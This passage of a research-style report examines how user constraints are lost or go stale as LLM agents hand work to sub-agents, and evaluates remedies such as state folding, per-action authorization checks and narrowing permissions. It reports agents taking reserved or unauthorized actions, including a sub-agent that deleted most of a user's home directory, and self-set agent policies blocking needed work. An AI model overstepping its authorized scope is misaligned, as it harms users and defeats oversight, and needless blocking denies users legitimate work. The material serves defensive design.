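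More than 70% of the lost constraints disappeared or weakened at the first handoff, regardless of the hierarchy's depth. Deeper hierarchies apparently did more harm because they had more agents that could act on the incomplete or weakened instructions. Removing the last level therefore reduces the harm more than it reduces the loss of constraints.

A strong lead model didn't prevent the loss either. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the constraint in 44.7% of tasks but rarely took a reserved action. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano carried out the work, reserved actions in the supervised arrangements rose from 1.0% to 24.9%. Sol's caution when carrying out the work had hidden the flaws in its briefs. Many companies will want to use this mixture of models to save money, and testing the lead model alone would not reveal the risk.

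### Keeping the current version of the request

Forwarding the original request can do harm if the user has since changed it. Suppose the marketplace's owner raises the cap to 800 sellers and drops a two-week deadline. The agents then need to know the new cap and reconsider any shortcut they took because of the deadline.

To study this, Zhang and colleagues represent a request as a set of goals, $G_t$, that the user edits from turn to turn. The user can add a goal, delete one, or replace one with another:

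$$G_{t+1} = G_t \cup \{g\} \qquad G_{t+1} = G_t \setminus \{g\} \qquad G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

Their benchmark, published in September 2026, draws on coding problems, database queries, summaries and other tasks. It adds plausible values the user later replaces and plausible constraints the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade, so an agent can't ignore the update and still pass by luck.

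Eight recent models gave fully correct answers to between 57.6% and 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final request in one message. When the request changed over the course of a dialogue, they gave fully correct answers to 18.4% to 26.4% in the hardest version. The dialogue's length explains little of this drop. With one model, a conversation with the same number of turns but no changes scored 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while the corresponding dialogue with changes scored 0.469.

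The researchers then tried to help one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on the medium version of the dialogues.

| What the model received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The final request in one message | 0.778 |
| The whole dialogue | 0.367 |
| The dialogue managed with rolling summaries | 0.354 |
| The dialogue managed with compaction | 0.392 |
| The dialogue plus an estimated current version | 0.467 |
| The dialogue plus the exact current version | 0.549 |

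Ordinary history management did not reliably help. A summary can contain both the old cap and the new one, leaving the model to work out which applies. A summary can also keep a plan based on the abandoned deadline, because the plan makes sense on its own.

The estimated version comes from a method called state folding. After each turn, a second model updates a list of the active requirements and removes any conclusions that depended on withdrawn requirements. The harness places this list just before the user's latest message. State folding raised the score by 0.100 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.171).

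The careful list may not be what helped. In a separate run, a neutral recap with the same number of model calls and a matching token budget scored 0.441, while the full method scored 0.428. The practical lesson may be to restate the current request before the agent acts. Even with the exact current version of the request, the model fell well short of its single-message score, so the old conversation still seems to interfere when it stays in the context. Starting a fresh agent with only the final request might work better.

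The extra model doesn't have to be large. One with 9 billion parameters kept the list about as well as one with 122 billion, although an untrained 2-billion-parameter model did much worse.

These tests involved one agent and one user. In a chain, the new version also has to reach sub-agents that the orchestrator has already briefed. A developer could number each version and have the harness stop an agent whose brief has an old number. That would be easy to build, but the experiments don't show how well it would work.

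### Checking actions against the request

The remedies so far are all meant to give an agent a better account of what the user wants. A developer can instead assume that some accounts will be wrong and check each action against the user's original request before the action takes effect.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a machine. A correct compiler preserves what the program means, and an agent should likewise preserve what the user means as it turns a request into actions. The paper sets four conditions for this. The most relevant to prompt attenuation is that every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The other three are that tools behave only as described, private data goes only where it should, and irrelevant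 material planted in a document doesn't affect the agent's judgment.

The position paper mainly concerns attacks and includes no experiments. It reviews 11 existing defenses and finds that none fully covers all four conditions. One, TaskShield, has a language model judge whether each action serves the user's goal, but that model can make mistakes or be manipulated by an attack. Another, Progent, applies fixed rules about which actions an agent may take. These rules are more predictable, but they protect only against what their author thought to include.

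Checking an action only against the user's goal would miss much of the damage from attenuation. If a user asks agents to cut costs but bans new vendors, an order placed with a new vendor can still serve the goal and trace back to a real user's instruction. The check also has to include the ban.

*MasDrift* tests a check that does this. Before the work starts, a separate agent reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes one rule for each tool. The harness keeps these rules outside the chain, where no handoff can alter them. For each action, it scores how well the details fit the permitted scope ($\rho$) and whether the user has authorized that kind of action ($\zeta$):

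$$\text{verdict} = \max(\rho, \zeta)$$

Both scores run from 0 to 2. For scope, 0 means the action fits, 1 means the fit is uncertain and 2 means it doesn't fit. For authorization, 0 means the request already permits the action, 1 means the user has to approve it later and 2 means the agent may never take it. The harness allows an action with a verdict of 0, asks for confirmation at 1 and refuses at 2. Drafting a batch of payments would score 0 on both, while issuing them would score at least 1 until the user approves.

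This check reduced unauthorized actions with every model configuration and lowered completed work by only 1.6 percentage points overall. It increased token use by 6.6% to 19.3%. In the main runs, the software automatically approved every request for confirmation, so the results don't show how much work would stall while a person decided. The agent that writes the rules can also misread the original instruction, and its error would then apply to every action.

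A program seems more reliable than a language model for the checks it can do. In one part of the *Signed but Not Safe* experiment, which used misleading tool results, Qwen3-8B made 61 decisions that broke a requirement. A checking program flagged 78.7% of them, while a language model with the same information flagged 59.0%. The language model also wrongly flagged far more correct decisions. However, a program can't judge whether a site suits furniture restorers, so a developer will probably need both.

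An action should leave a record of who authorized it. For an order from a new vendor, the record could give the user's exact words, the version of the request, the name of the person who approved the exception and the order the approval covers. The record also has to show whether the approval was verified. Hu points out in *Silence Is Endorsement* that a handoff can keep the claim that an action is authorized but lose the label "unverified".

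### Narrowing permissions at each handoff

In July 2026, a user asked a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory. According to *MasDrift*, a sub-agent issued a command that deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the incident to an agent that had access to the whole file system, access the request had not authorized.

If the sub-agent had received access to the project directory alone, it could not have deleted the rest, however badly its brief described the task. If $P_0$ is what the user permits and $P_k$ is what an agent may do after $k$ handoffs, the rule that permissions never grow along the chain is

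$$P_k \sqsubseteq P_{k-1} \sqsubseteq \dots \sqsubseteq P_0$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "allows no more than".

Narrower permissions limit the damage from a lost instruction, but they don't restore it. A sub-agent restricted to the project directory could still delete the wrong files there, because its permissions don't specify which files the user wanted cleaned up.

*MasDrift* tested a version in which each agent passed a policy to the next and could only keep or tighten it. No agent took an unauthorized action, but the policies blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required. Depending on the model, completed work fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points, and token use rose by 16.2% to 42.0%.

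The delegating agents couldn't predict what later agents would need, so they removed too many permissions. The same agents had also been leaving the user's limits out of their briefs, so their handoffs were too loose in some ways and too strict in others. It is probably safer for a developer to set each role's permissions in advance, or for the harness to derive them from the original request, as the check described above does.

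### Matching remedies to losses

The next table matches the remedies to the forms of loss. "Tested" means an experiment found a benefit, and "plausible" means the remedy should help but the evidence is indirect. *MasDrift* counts omitted and weakened constraints together, so its results support both columns. Experiments support state folding only against outdated instructions, which is a separate problem.

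| Remedy | Omission | Weakening | Replacement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the request | Tested, mainly on mathematics | Plausible | Plausible | Longer contexts |
| Write constraints as fields and check them | Tested, with mixed results | Tested | Plausible | Refused work and errors in the records |
| Use fewer handoffs | Tested | Tested | Plausible | Less work completed on some tasks |
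| Keep a current version | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | An extra model call after each turn |
| Check each action | Limits harm, tested | Limits harm, tested | Limits harm if a constraint rules out the default, plausible | More tokens and some delay |
| Narrow permissions | Limits harm, tested | Limits harm, tested | Little effect within the permitted area | Much required work blocked if agents set the limits |
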